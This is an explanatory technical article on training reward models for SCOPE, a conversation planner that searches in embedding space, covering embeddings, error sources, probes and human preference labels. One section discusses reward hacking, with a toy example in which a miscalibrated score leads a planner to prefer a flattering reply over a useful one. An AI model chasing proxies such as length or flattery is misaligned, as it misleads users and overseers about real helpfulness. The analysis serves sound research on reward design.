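# Learning a reward model in semantic space for conversations: data sources, training objectives and failure modes

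## What the reward model does in a conversation planner

A large language model (LLM) can usually produce several acceptable replies to the same message. A conversation planner chooses among them by simulating how the conversation might continue after each one, scoring the simulated continuations, and sending the user the reply whose continuations score best. The scores come from a reward model, a function learned from data that takes a conversation or a reply and returns a number meant to measure how good it is.

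Looking ahead matters because replies that seem equally good can lead to different conversations. In an example from *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a safety classifier rates two candidate replies as harmless, but one of them mentions vapes, and simulated users sometimes move from there to drugs. A program that scored only the immediate reply would have no basis for choosing the safer one.

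### The planning problem

Chen and colleagues' planner, SCOPE, treats a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, a customer-service chatbot must choose how to reply to a user who has just written "My refund still hasn't arrived."

- The *state* is the conversation so far, ending with a user's message. Here it is everything up to and including the complaint.
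- An *action* is a reply that the chatbot could send, such as an apology or a request for the order number.
- The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state after a given reply. The user may supply the order number, or may give up and leave.
- The *per-turn reward* is a number for one exchange, for instance a rating from 0 to 1 of how well it served the user. It can depend on the user's answer as well as on the reply, so the planner has to estimate it before the answer comes.

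A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. SCOPE uses γ = 0.9, so a reward one turn later counts at 90% of its size and a reward two turns later at 81%. The planner looks for the reply *a* that gives the largest value of

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, T is the transition probability, R is the per-turn reward, and V(s′) is the largest Q available from s′ onwards. In words, this is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over what the user might say.

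Suppose the apology earns an immediate reward of 0.3 and leads to a state worth 0.2. Its value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48. Asking for the order number earns no immediate reward. With probability 0.8 the user supplies the number and the conversation reaches a state worth 1; otherwise the user leaves, a state worth 0. The value of asking is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A planner therefore asks for the number, while a program that maximised the immediate reward would apologise.

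Much of the work on training chatbots from human feedback ignores rewards from later turns. Many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others and maximise the expected reward of a single response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Such a method needs a reward model that correctly ranks the replies to one prompt. A planner also adds up rewards from different turns, so a given score must mean the same thing at turn one as at turn five.

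### Why search over text is slow

Nobody knows the true transition function, so a planner needs a simulator. The direct solution is to have an LLM play the user. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) does this with GDP-Zero, a planner that prompts one LLM to propose the chatbot's next move, write the reply, write the user's answer and estimate the chance of success. The task was to persuade people to donate to a charity. Five simulations took 18 seconds, twenty took 75 and fifty took 740. An LLM judge preferred the planned reply to an unplanned one about half the time with five simulations and 59% of the time with fifty. Changing one exploration setting gave nearly 58% with only ten simulations, so the number of simulations isn't the only factor. The study with live participants cut the search to ten simulations, which still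 took around 35 seconds.

LLMs have become faster since 2023, but the number of calls remains a problem. The planner in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) looks only one step ahead, yet it makes one LLM call to propose K actions, K calls to predict their results, and one more to choose. With K = 5, that is seven times as many calls per step as a standard agent makes. The algorithm in *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) looks further ahead by continuing each candidate reply for up to a set number of steps with a simulated user and a simulated agent, but it does this to build training data, when no user is waiting. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) reduces the delay in live use by having the LLM predict several likely messages while the user is still typing and reason about each in advance. This saves less time when the user writes something else, because less of the prepared reasoning can be reused.

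In Chen and colleagues' tests, their own text-based comparison planner took an average of 16.63 seconds per rollout (one simulated continuation of the conversation) at a search depth of six. A planner needs many rollouts before its averages are reliable, but someone chatting expects an answer in a few seconds.

### Moving the search into embeddings

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors, so "My refund still hasn't arrived" and "I'm waiting for my money back" should be close together even though they share almost no words. The semantic space is the space of all such vectors, and a conversation is a path through it with one point for each state.

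This allows a simulator that needs much less computation. A transition model, a comparatively small network trained on past conversations, predicts the next point from the current one, so no LLM has to write the chatbot's reply or the user's answer. Chen and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per rollout this way, about 92 times faster than with text. At those average speeds, SCOPE can run about sixteen rollouts in three seconds, while the text planner would not finish its first. Sixteen is still a small number, since it allows only about three rollouts for each of five candidate replies.

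Planning over learned vectors predates SCOPE. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) applies learned transitions between text embeddings to classical planning benchmarks, and it traces the form of its method to work on learned "world models" that goes back to 2018. Conversation is harder in at least one respect, because even someone who has understood the conversation perfectly can't be certain what the user will say next.

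Simulating a conversation in semantic space is faster than generating text, but it produces predicted vectors instead of words. A planner that works in text can often compute its reward with a rule, such as counting the harmful words in an exchange or measuring the length of the user's message. These rules can't be applied to a vector, so a planner in semantic space needs a learned reward model even when its builder already has an exact rule for scoring text. The reward model has to estimate from the vector what the rule would have computed from the text.

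In its simplest form, the reward model is a weighted sum, which Liu and colleagues write as r = η · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is the vector for a prompt x and a response y, and η holds one weight for each number in the vector. The vector has 4,096 numbers in SCOPE and in several models with about seven billion parameters. A reward model can also be a deeper network, as SCOPE allows, but the weighted sum is enough to show most of what goes wrong.

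### How SCOPE chooses a reply

SCOPE trains its models once, before anyone talks to the chatbot. For the transition model, Chen and colleagues embedded every turn in a large public collection of conversations between people and LLMs, then trained two networks, one to predict how the chatbot's reply will move the conversation's embedding and one to predict how the user's answer will move it next. Both are probabilistic, so repeated draws from the same point give different continuations, as conversations with different people would. The reward model is another network, trained to predict a score from a conversation's embedding. Chen and colleagues tried two scores, the total length of the user's messages (as a stand-in for engagement) and a safety classifier's harmfulness rating. They could skip the training for harmfulness because their embedding came from inside that same classifier, whose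 last layer already converted it into a rating.

When a user's message arrives, the planner goes through these steps:

1. An LLM writes five candidate replies.
2. The embedding network computes a vector for the conversation so far, and another for the conversation with each candidate added. The difference between the two stands for the candidate, as a movement in semantic space.
3. From the current point, the planner uses the transition model to sample possible next states, new chatbot replies from those states, further user answers, and so on down to a fixed depth.
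4. The reward model scores the points along each path. SCOPE takes the reward for a turn to be the change in score from one point to the next, and adds these up with the discount.
5. When the time budget runs out, the planner returns the candidate with the highest estimated value. The user answers, and the procedure starts again.

Only the five candidates in the first step exist as text. The transition model produces everything after them as vectors, and these vectors make up nearly all of what the reward model scores.

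Monte Carlo tree search chooses which paths to sample. It builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for each reply, then repeats four steps. First, it walks down the tree, at each state choosing the reply with the largest Q(s, a) + λ√(log N(s) / N(s, a)), where N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried that reply there, and λ is a constant. The square-root term is large for rarely tried replies, which leads the search to try them again. Second, when it reaches an untried reply, it samples a new state and adds it to the tree. Third, it plays out the rest of the conversation with random replies. Fourth, it uses the total reward to update the running average for every reply on the path. If a reply has an average of 2.0 after four visits and the fifth brings 3.0, the average becomes 2.2. As visits accumulate, the search spends more of them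 on replies with high averages. With only about three visits to each candidate, it can do little of this, and the estimates depend heavily on the random play-outs.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, counting later turns moves a reply from first to last among five candidate replies. The user asks for the chatbot's favourite Hollywood actor and actress, and the reward is the length of the user's messages. A method that looks only one turn ahead averages the reward over five user answers that an LLM simulates for each reply. It gives its highest value, 0.47, to a reply that just names Tom Hanks and Emma Stone. SCOPE, which looks further ahead, gives that reply its lowest value, 2.93. It gives its highest, 3.44, to a reply that names the same two people but calls the question a tough one and comments on their films. Chen and colleagues picked this example, and it does not establish which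 method is right.

### What the equivalence proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that the best reply in semantic space is also the best reply in the real conversation if three assumptions hold. The embedding must be a one-to-one correspondence between conversations and points in semantic space. The transition model must give the exact probability of every transition, and the reward model must return exactly the same reward as the original function.

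The proof is short and amounts to a change of labels. If the probabilities and rewards are the same in both versions of the problem, the planner computes the same values from them. If every reply also has its own vector, the vector with the highest value corresponds to the reply with the highest value. The only difficulty is whether these assumptions hold.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data, imperfect training and information lost in the embedding may make exact models impossible in practice. To support their method, they cite experiments in which SCOPE collected more reward than the methods they compared it with. They also point out that the planner doesn't need exact models, because errors that leave the ranking of the candidate replies unchanged do not alter its choice. This is important, but the proof gives no bound on how much the planner loses when errors do change the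 ranking.

Part of the first assumption cannot hold for real text. There are only countably many finite texts, but a continuous space has uncountably many points, so most points in semantic space correspond to no conversation. This can be a problem for the planner, because SCOPE's transition model can output any vector, including ones that are not embeddings of real conversations.

The builder chooses the reward in the third assumption. If that reward is the length of the user's messages, a planner that meets every assumption will be perfectly good at getting long messages, including long complaints.

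### Three ways for the score to be wrong

Write z for a point in semantic space, u(z) for the true reward there (the quality that the builder wants), ℓ(z) for what the labels measure on average, and r̂(z) for the learned score. The total error splits into two parts:

r̂(z) − u(z) = [r̂(z) − ℓ(z)] + [ℓ(z) − u(z)]

The labels record a proxy for the true reward, a measurable quantity such as message length or a thumbs-up. The first bracket is fit error, which occurs when the model has not learned this proxy correctly because the labels were few or noisy, or because the model was too simple. The second bracket is label error, the difference between the proxy and the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes length and flattery as typical features that earn high scores without making an answer better.

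Both brackets depend on z. A builder can check the fit only at points with labels, but the planner moves wherever the score is high, which may be where there are no labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model that predicts well on its training data is not guaranteed to behave well on the different set of responses that optimisation produces. Wang and colleagues likewise place the breakdown in regions that the training data represented only weakly. The remedy is to collect labelled data that cover the directions in which the planner can move.

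A toy example shows how the three differ. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the user's problem is solved, and the second measures how flattering the assistant has been. (Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and hardly any have such a plain meaning.) The true reward is only the first number. The learned score is a weighted sum of both, so the correct weights are 1 for the solution and 0 for flattery.

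From the same starting state, a plain reply takes the conversation to (0.6, 0.1) and a flattering reply takes it to (0.4, 0.7). The plain reply is better because its first coordinate is higher, but under each of the three failures the flattering reply scores higher.

Label error can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If the builder trains on thumbs-up ratings, and users reward flattery half as strongly as a solution, the model learns a weight of 1 for solutions and 0.5 for flattery.

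In a fit error, the labels measure how far the problem is solved, but they are few and noisy, and the estimates come out at 0.8 and 0.3.

The data can lack coverage even when the labels are exact and plentiful. If the scores for flattery and progress on the problem happened to be equal throughout every logged conversation, any two weights that add up to 1 would give each of those conversations its correct score. Many fitting methods are biased toward small weights and would give 0.5 and 0.5.

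| Case | Weight on solution | Weight on flattery | Score of plain reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Label error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Fit error | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Lack of coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The planner makes the same mistake in the last three rows, but the usual check catches only one of the three faults. That check compares the model's scores with the labels on a set of held-out conversations. It reveals the fit error, which more labels of the same kind will reduce. The model with the label error passes perfectly because the test relies on the same thumbs-up ratings that misled it. The model that lacks coverage also passes perfectly, because the test conversations come from the same logs, in which flattery and progress always go together. Detecting the lack of coverage would require a label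 for a conversation like the one at (0.4, 0.7), where the assistant flatters a user whose problem is still mostly unsolved.

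## Choosing the embedding the reward model reads

In the toy example, the embedding happened to record how far the user's problem was solved, but an off-the-shelf embedding may not. The reward model receives only the vector, so information missing from the vector can't affect the score, and information recorded faintly is hard to learn from a limited number of labels. Changing the embedding later also means retraining both the reward model, which reads its vectors, and the transition model, which predicts them.

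### Where the vector can come from

A general sentence encoder is a network built to produce embeddings. It computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and then combines these vectors into one (pooling), often by averaging. Such encoders are small and fast, and their vectors often have about a thousand numbers. People use them mostly for search, where a text's subject matters much more than its quality.

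Embeddings can also come from an LLM's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token in a text. In a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, so it can serve as the text's embedding. The LLM uses this vector to predict what comes next, which should help a transition model. If the same LLM also writes the candidate replies, it has already computed these vectors, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation.

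A builder can also take the embedding from a model already trained to judge text. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds reward models in the usual way. It adds one linear layer to a seven-billion-parameter LLM to turn the last token's vector into a score, then trains the combined model on pairs of better and worse replies. This training pushes the information that the score depends on into a form that a weighted sum can use, which makes the last token's vector an embedding suited to judging.

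SCOPE takes its 4,096-number embedding from the second-last layer of Llama Guard 2, Meta's eight-billion-parameter safety classifier. Because the last layer is linear, it gives Chen and colleagues ready-made weights η for harmfulness.

The drawback is that training a safety classifier does little to make its embedding capture things unrelated to safety, such as whether a refund arrived. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used the same embedding to predict the length of the user's messages. In conversations started with openers from a collection of everyday dialogues, an LLM playing the user wrote 148 more tokens over five turns when SCOPE chose the replies than when they were chosen at random. The embedding must have kept some information that helps predict length. Their ablations vary the transition model and the search depth but not the embedding, so they don't show whether another embedding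 would have done better.

### When conversations share a vector

Suppose several conversations have exactly the same embedding but different true rewards u₁, u₂, and so on. Any reward model that reads this embedding must give them all the same score, c. Its mean squared error on the group is

mean of (uᵢ − c)² = Var(u) + (ū − c)²

where ū is the group's average reward. The best possible score is c = ū, which removes the second term and leaves the variance. Over a whole dataset, the lowest achievable squared error is the average of these within-group variances, E[Var(u | z)].

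In the toy example, an encoder might record flattery but not whether the problem is solved. Four conversations all have a flattery value of 0.4, but their true rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best single score for them is their mean, 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.05. The typical error is therefore about 0.22, slightly more than the 0.2 difference in true reward between the plain reply and the flattering one. More labels or a larger network would not reduce this error. On held-out conversations it would look like label noise, because both appear as variation that the model can't predict.

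*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts to a decoder-only LLM have different last-token hidden states with probability one. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so small that random initialization has no chance of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting in which the vectors differ, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the parameters onto that set. They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

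This supports half of the one-to-one assumption in SCOPE's proof, namely that different conversations have different vectors. It holds for conversations that fit in the model's context window, if the builder takes the vector at the last token. Taken literally, it also implies that the error floor is zero.

Separating two conversations' vectors slightly helps only a little, because a reward model's score can change only so much over a small distance. Suppose the conversations have true rewards of 0 and 1, their vectors are a distance d apart, and the learned score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The two scores then differ by at most Ld, so if Ld is below 1, the mean squared error on the pair is at least (1 − Ld)²/4. At d = 0 this minimum is 0.25, the variance of the two rewards. With L = 2 and d = 0.1 it is 0.16, only about a third lower.

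A steeper score could separate the pair, but learning it would take many labels in that small region. The planner also feeds the reward model predicted vectors, which differ from the true ones. If the typical prediction error is larger than d, a steep score mostly amplifies that error. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt from hidden states has a similar limit, because its guarantee covers only errors smaller than half the distance between the closest alternatives. It also needs the vector at every token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the full set of vectors, and describes efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. A reward model gets only one vector, which is inexact during planning, so how strongly the vector encodes a feature matters more than whether it encodes the feature at all.

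### Negation

Many encoders represent negation weakly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase that people rated almost identical in meaning, and a negated version. Eight of nine encoders placed the negated version closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed both equally close. On a larger set of close paraphrases, eight encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time on average.

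A harder benchmark mixes negations with antonyms and tests whether a model can pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing gives 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%. Three embedders built on LLMs averaged 65%, but they ranged from 55% to 82%, so building on an LLM does not guarantee a high score.

These tests use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two whole vectors. A reward model instead learns its own weights, and Cao's remedy suggests how much that can help. He left the encoder unchanged and multiplied each number in the vector by a weight reflecting how well that number separates paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average on the harder benchmark from 59% to 74%, and the average for LLM-based embedders from 65% to 77%, which shows that the vectors already contained the information. But weights learned from simple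 negations added only about two points on that benchmark, so a builder needs labelled conversations with the kinds of negation that users write.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in fairly similar directions for different concepts (average cosine 0.62). This makes negation easy to detect but can cause problems for a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If "not" moved every embedding identically, it would change the scores of "helpful" and "harmful" by the same amount, although the first should fall and the second should rise. A linear model therefore has to rely on the part of the movement that differs between concepts. A network with a hidden layer can also learn that the effect of "not" depends on the word it applies to.

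### Length, order and truncation

Pooling causes trouble in long conversations. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, analyse an idealised encoder that averages the vectors of a text's k sentences, each scaled to length one. Let C be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences. The average distance between the text's embedding and its own sentences is then

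1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

This is 0.05 for ten sentences on nearly the same subject (C = 0.1) and 0.26 for ten more varied sentences (C = 0.5). Real encoders process the whole text together, so Gao and colleagues tested the relationship on groups of ten sentences from scientific articles. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88. They conclude that changes of subject push the embeddings of long texts together more than length itself does.

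Averaging also shrinks the effect of each new reply. If a conversation's embedding is the average μ of n sentence vectors, adding a sentence with vector v moves it by (v − μ)/(n + 1). The fifth sentence therefore moves the embedding a fifth of the way from μ to v, and the fiftieth moves it a fiftieth of the way. SCOPE represents each candidate reply by how it moves the conversation's embedding, so with an averaging encoder the five candidates would become harder to tell apart as the conversation went on. A builder can rescale the movements, but this also enlarges the transition model's errors. SCOPE's embedding is the input to a classifier's last layer rather than an average of sentences, so the calculation doesn't apply to it directly.

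Pure averaging would lose the order of sentences completely. A user who writes "It's broken" and later "It works now" would have the same vector as one who writes them in the reverse order, and the error floor would apply in full. Real encoders also encode position, but the mixture of sentences still accounts for most of the result. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) embedded each sentence of a document separately and fitted a weighted sum of these vectors to the embedding of the whole document. The weighted sum explained about 88% of the variance on average, though they measured this on the same data they used for the fit.

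The weights were largest for sentences near the beginning, even after Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so the cause isn't just that writers put important things first. In encoders that use rotary position encoding (a common way of marking each token's position), inserting irrelevant text at the start lowered the similarity to the original document to 0.82, compared with 0.97 for an insertion at the end. The difference was much smaller in another family of encoders, 0.98 against nearly 1. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists several other studies that found too much weight on the beginning of a text.

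Favouring the start of the text is a problem for a conversation planner, because the candidate replies differ only in the latest turn, and the latest turns usually show whether the user got what they wanted. However, none of these experiments swapped turns in a conversation, so the size of the effect in conversations is uncertain.

When input exceeds an encoder's limit, software usually cuts it from the end, as Lee and colleagues did. In a long conversation this would remove the candidate reply. All five candidates would then have the same vector, each movement would be zero, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. Cheng and colleagues limited their input to 512 tokens and cut from the start to keep the reply. This is much better for a planner, but it discards the opening of the conversation, which may contain the user's original request.

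### Frozen embeddings against fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a whole LLM as a reward model can change the embedding and strengthen information it encoded only weakly. Fitting a small network to frozen vectors takes much less compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on single replies rather than planned conversations.

The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset with two tasks, Helpful and Harmless, and LLMs wrote ten replies to each prompt. Training used between 500 and 10,000 pairs of these replies. Gemma-2B, an LLM with about two billion parameters, turned the text into vectors of 2,048 numbers. The small reward model was a three-layer network with 256 hidden units and roughly 590,000 weights. It was compared with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.

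Sun and colleagues labelled these pairs with a "golden" reward model instead of human annotators. They treated this existing model's scores as correct and used them to decide which reply in each pair was better. They then imitated careless annotators by adding errors, more often where the two scores were close. The resulting error rates were about 5%, 30%, 40% and 45%, compared with 50% for random labels.

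The table gives their times for training on 10,000 samples and evaluating 4,000. LightGBM is a method that combines many decision trees.

| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | not given |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Fine-tuned Gemma-2B | not given | 4,755 seconds |

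On the GPU, the fine-tuned Gemma-2B took about 144 times as long as the small network. (The paper's text gives about two hours for a Gemma-2B training run, but its table gives 79 minutes.) The times for the small models must leave out the time spent computing the embeddings, but a builder only has to compute them once and can then reuse them. Sun and colleagues trained and tested 12,000 small models in less than a day on one CPU server to study whether averaging several of them helps.

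The small models beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting, and their results varied less from run to run. They did as well as the fine-tuned Gemma-2B, or better, when labels were few or very noisy. This makes sense because a model with fewer adjustable weights is less able to fit labeling errors. The small models matched Gemma-2B throughout on Harmless but fell behind on Helpful, because the fine-tuned model gained more there from additional and more accurate labels.

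Sun and colleagues don't explain why results differ between the tasks. One plausible reason is that harmful replies often differ from harmless ones in subject and wording, which embeddings capture well, while helpfulness can depend on a detail such as whether a date is right. If so, results for predicting whether the user's problem was solved should be closer to those on Helpful.

The golden model supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the experiment only measures how well each method reproduces that model's judgments. People make different kinds of mistakes and may care about things the golden model doesn't measure. Gemma-2B is also small, and a larger model might give better frozen vectors.

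*Reusing Embeddings* is a position paper that argues for reusing fixed embeddings to save computation, but it also presents the case against doing so. Deep learning has repeatedly done better when training adjusts the whole network for the task instead of building on fixed features. Computing costs keep falling, so the saving matters less each year, and Sun and colleagues accept that their position may hold only for a limited time. They add that current LLM embeddings were designed for generating text, and that fine-tuning can do better when labels are plentiful and clear.

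The builder of a planner in semantic space can fine-tune an LLM as a reward model, freeze it, use the layer below its score as the embedding, and only then train the transition model. SCOPE gets something similar by reusing Llama Guard 2. Fine-tuning first suits a builder who has thousands of reliable labels and has settled on what to reward. With only a few hundred labels, or a reward that is likely to change, frozen general-purpose embeddings are a safer start, because a new reward then requires training only a small new network.

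### A short test of an embedding

A builder can compare candidate embeddings before training a transition model on any of them. The basic tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to frozen vectors to test what information can be read from them.

1. Label a few hundred conversations as carefully as possible for the true reward, and set aside a fifth of them. All the turns of one conversation must go on the same side of the split. The conversations should come from the setting where the chatbot will work, since the learned transitions in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* failed on domains absent from their training data.
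2. Compute the vectors and fit a weighted sum to the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred labels perfectly, even random ones.
3. Compare the squared error on the held-out conversations with the variance of their labels, which is about the error of always guessing the average. If the variance is 0.08 and the error is 0.03, the probe explains about 63% of the variance. If the error is 0.078, it explains almost nothing.
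4. Fit a small network to the same vectors. If it does much better than the weighted sum, the information is there but needs a nonlinear reward model.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information isn't the reason a probe on hidden states fails, but the planner can't use information that neither a weighted sum nor a small network can learn to extract with the available labels. In that case, the builder should try another embedding or fine-tune one.

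A good probe result can also mislead. If most logged conversations about refunds end badly, a probe can predict the outcome from the subject alone. The remedy is to write pairs of conversations that differ in one respect and check how the probe's score changes.

| What changes | Conversation A | Conversation B | Score of B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | "The refund arrived." | "The money came through." | About the same |
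| Negation | "The refund arrived." | "The refund hasn't arrived." | Lower |
| Order | "It's broken", then "It works now" | "It works now", then "It's broken" | Lower |
| Surrounding talk | Problem solved after two turns | Same, with twenty turns on other subjects first | About the same |
| Length limit | Very long conversation ending in a useful reply | Same, ending in a useless reply | Lower |

A change in score is meaningful only if it is larger than the changes the rewordings cause. Cao's test sets, which group a sentence with a paraphrase and a negation, are a convenient model. Suppose the probe gives 0.80 to "The refund arrived", 0.70 to the paraphrase and 0.75 to the negation. The score fell for the negation, as it should, but it fell further for the harmless paraphrase, so the embedding fails on this example. One example proves little, and even 100 pairs can leave doubt. A probe that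 guessed at random would get the direction right about 50 times, give or take five, so 60 correct answers would be only weak evidence that the embedding records the difference.

Once the builder has a transition model, they can compare these gaps with the model's prediction errors. For logged conversations, they can use the probe to score both the predicted next vector and the real one. If the two scores typically differ by 0.3 and a negation changes the score by only 0.15, the planner will usually fail to distinguish a solved problem from an unsolved one, even though the probe can do so in real text.

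## Collecting preference labels from people

Once a builder has an embedding, the reward model needs labels, and the most direct way to get them is to ask people. Most projects collect preference pairs, each with two replies or conversations and a label for the better one. How much of the conversation the rater sees affects what a planner can learn from the pair.

### What a rater can judge

Raters can give four kinds of judgment:

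- *Two replies to one message.* The rater reads the conversation so far and picks the better reply.
- *Two continuations of one conversation.* The conversation splits after one message, each branch runs for several more exchanges, and the rater picks the better branch.
- *Two whole conversations.* These can involve different users with different problems.
- *One conversation.* The rater scores it on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

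Reading time accounts for much of the difference in cost. The table below assumes that each exchange has 150 words, 100 of them in the reply, and that a rater reads 250 words a minute. It also assumes that the conversation so far has three exchanges, each continuation adds five, and a whole conversation has eight.

| Judgment | Words to read | Minutes | Judgments in 100 hours | What a planner can learn |
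|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies | 650 | 2.6 | 2,300 | Which reply looks better now |
| Two continuations | 1,950 | 7.8 | 770 | Which branch turned out better, later turns included |
| Two whole conversations | 2,400 | 9.6 | 625 | Which of two different situations ended better |
| One conversation | 1,200 | 4.8 | 1,250 | How good a conversation is on a fixed scale |

Continuations also cost more to produce. A chat log contains only one continuation from each point, because the user saw only one reply. To get a second, the builder must pay someone to continue the conversation from the same point or have an LLM play the user. The LLM is cheaper, but it may not behave like real users.

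Rating a single conversation is cheaper than comparing two whole ones, and ratings put every conversation on the same scale. But one rater can give a 4 where another would give a 3, so differences between raters can look like differences between conversations. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both conversations.

### Why single-reply comparisons reveal little about later turns

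The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to connect comparisons with scores. It assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this model to multi-step problems in two ways. If raters compare two complete paths from the same starting state, r is the total reward along each path. If they compare two single actions, r is the action's Q-value, which includes reward from later turns. The second version assumes that raters can judge from the reply alone how the conversation will turn out.

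In the refund example, changing that assumption reverses the majority preference. The apology had a higher immediate reward than asking for the order number (0.3 against 0) but a lower long-run value (0.48 against 0.72). Raters who judge the immediate reward prefer the apology 57% of the time, since σ(0.3) = 0.57. Raters who foresee the consequences prefer it only 44% of the time, since σ(−0.24) = 0.44. The builder cannot tell from the labels whether raters judged immediate reward or long-run value.

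A planner should add up the reward model's score over turns if the score estimates the immediate reward. It shouldn't add up Q-value estimates, because each one already includes the later turns, which would then be counted more than once.

A further problem remains even when raters answer exactly the question the builder intended. Suppose the reward model adds an arbitrary number c(x) to the score of every reply to message x. The difference between two replies to that message is then

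[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so the predicted preferences stay the same. Comparisons within one message therefore can't establish whether a satisfied user is a better state than an angry one who is about to leave. A planner needs to know this, because its rollouts lead to different states.

Comparing replies to different messages provides some information that comparing replies to the same message does not. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found in *Reviving The Classics* that, in most cases, a reward model learned more per label from comparisons across messages than from comparisons within one message. Their labels came from existing reward models, which can score any two replies on one scale. People may find it much harder to say whether a good apology to one user is better than a good recipe for another.

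Raters who compare continuations can see what the user said next, so they don't have to predict it. But the result of a single continuation depends partly on luck. In the refund example, asking for the order number succeeds 80% of the time. If a rater compares one continuation of each reply, the branch with the better first reply loses in the other 20% of cases, even if the rater makes no mistakes. The label is still correct about the two branches, so it can train a model that scores paths. But it is noisy evidence about the first reply alone, so the builder needs several continuations of each reply to compare first replies.

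Some labelled pairs should contain branches of different lengths. Comparisons between branches of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, because adding 0.5 to every turn changes both totals equally. But if the planner's rollouts can end early, that same 0.5 adds 1.0 to a conversation that solves the problem in two turns and 2.5 to one that takes five.

### The main human datasets

MILABOT, which Serban and colleagues built for Amazon's Alexa Prize and described in 2017, was an early chatbot that learned to score replies from crowd ratings. Crowd workers read part of a conversation and rated possible next replies from 1 to 5, without seeing what happened after each reply. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and the chatbot used the predictions to choose among the replies that its many component systems proposed.

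For Anthropic's 2022 HH data, crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at a time, and they picked one instead of rating each. In the Helpful part, they picked the more useful reply. In the Harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. Sun and colleagues report 40,000 prompts for each part. Many of the prompts that raters read are conversations with several turns, but each label concerns a single reply.

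For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank several replies to one prompt, which yields more comparisons for the same reading time. Under the assumptions in the table, a rater who ranks four replies reads 850 words in 3.4 minutes and produces six pairs. Judging six pairs separately would take almost 16 minutes. The six pairs from a ranking carry less information than six independent ones, because they all come from one person reading the replies once.

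Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights still converge on the right ones when rankings are split into pairs. Fitting whole rankings is more precise once there are many labels, and in their simulations this advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. They also cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven options.

Newer collections are broader. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) offers open, human-annotated preferences across diverse tasks and languages. Breadth helps a planner whose users write in several languages or ask about code as well as refunds. It doesn't replace labels on later turns, so a builder who wants those will probably have to collect them:

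1. Take a logged conversation from the setting where the chatbot will work, and stop it at a user's message.
2. Write two replies, and have a person or a simulated user continue each branch for as many exchanges as the planner looks ahead.
3. Show both branches to a rater in random order, without naming the system that wrote them.
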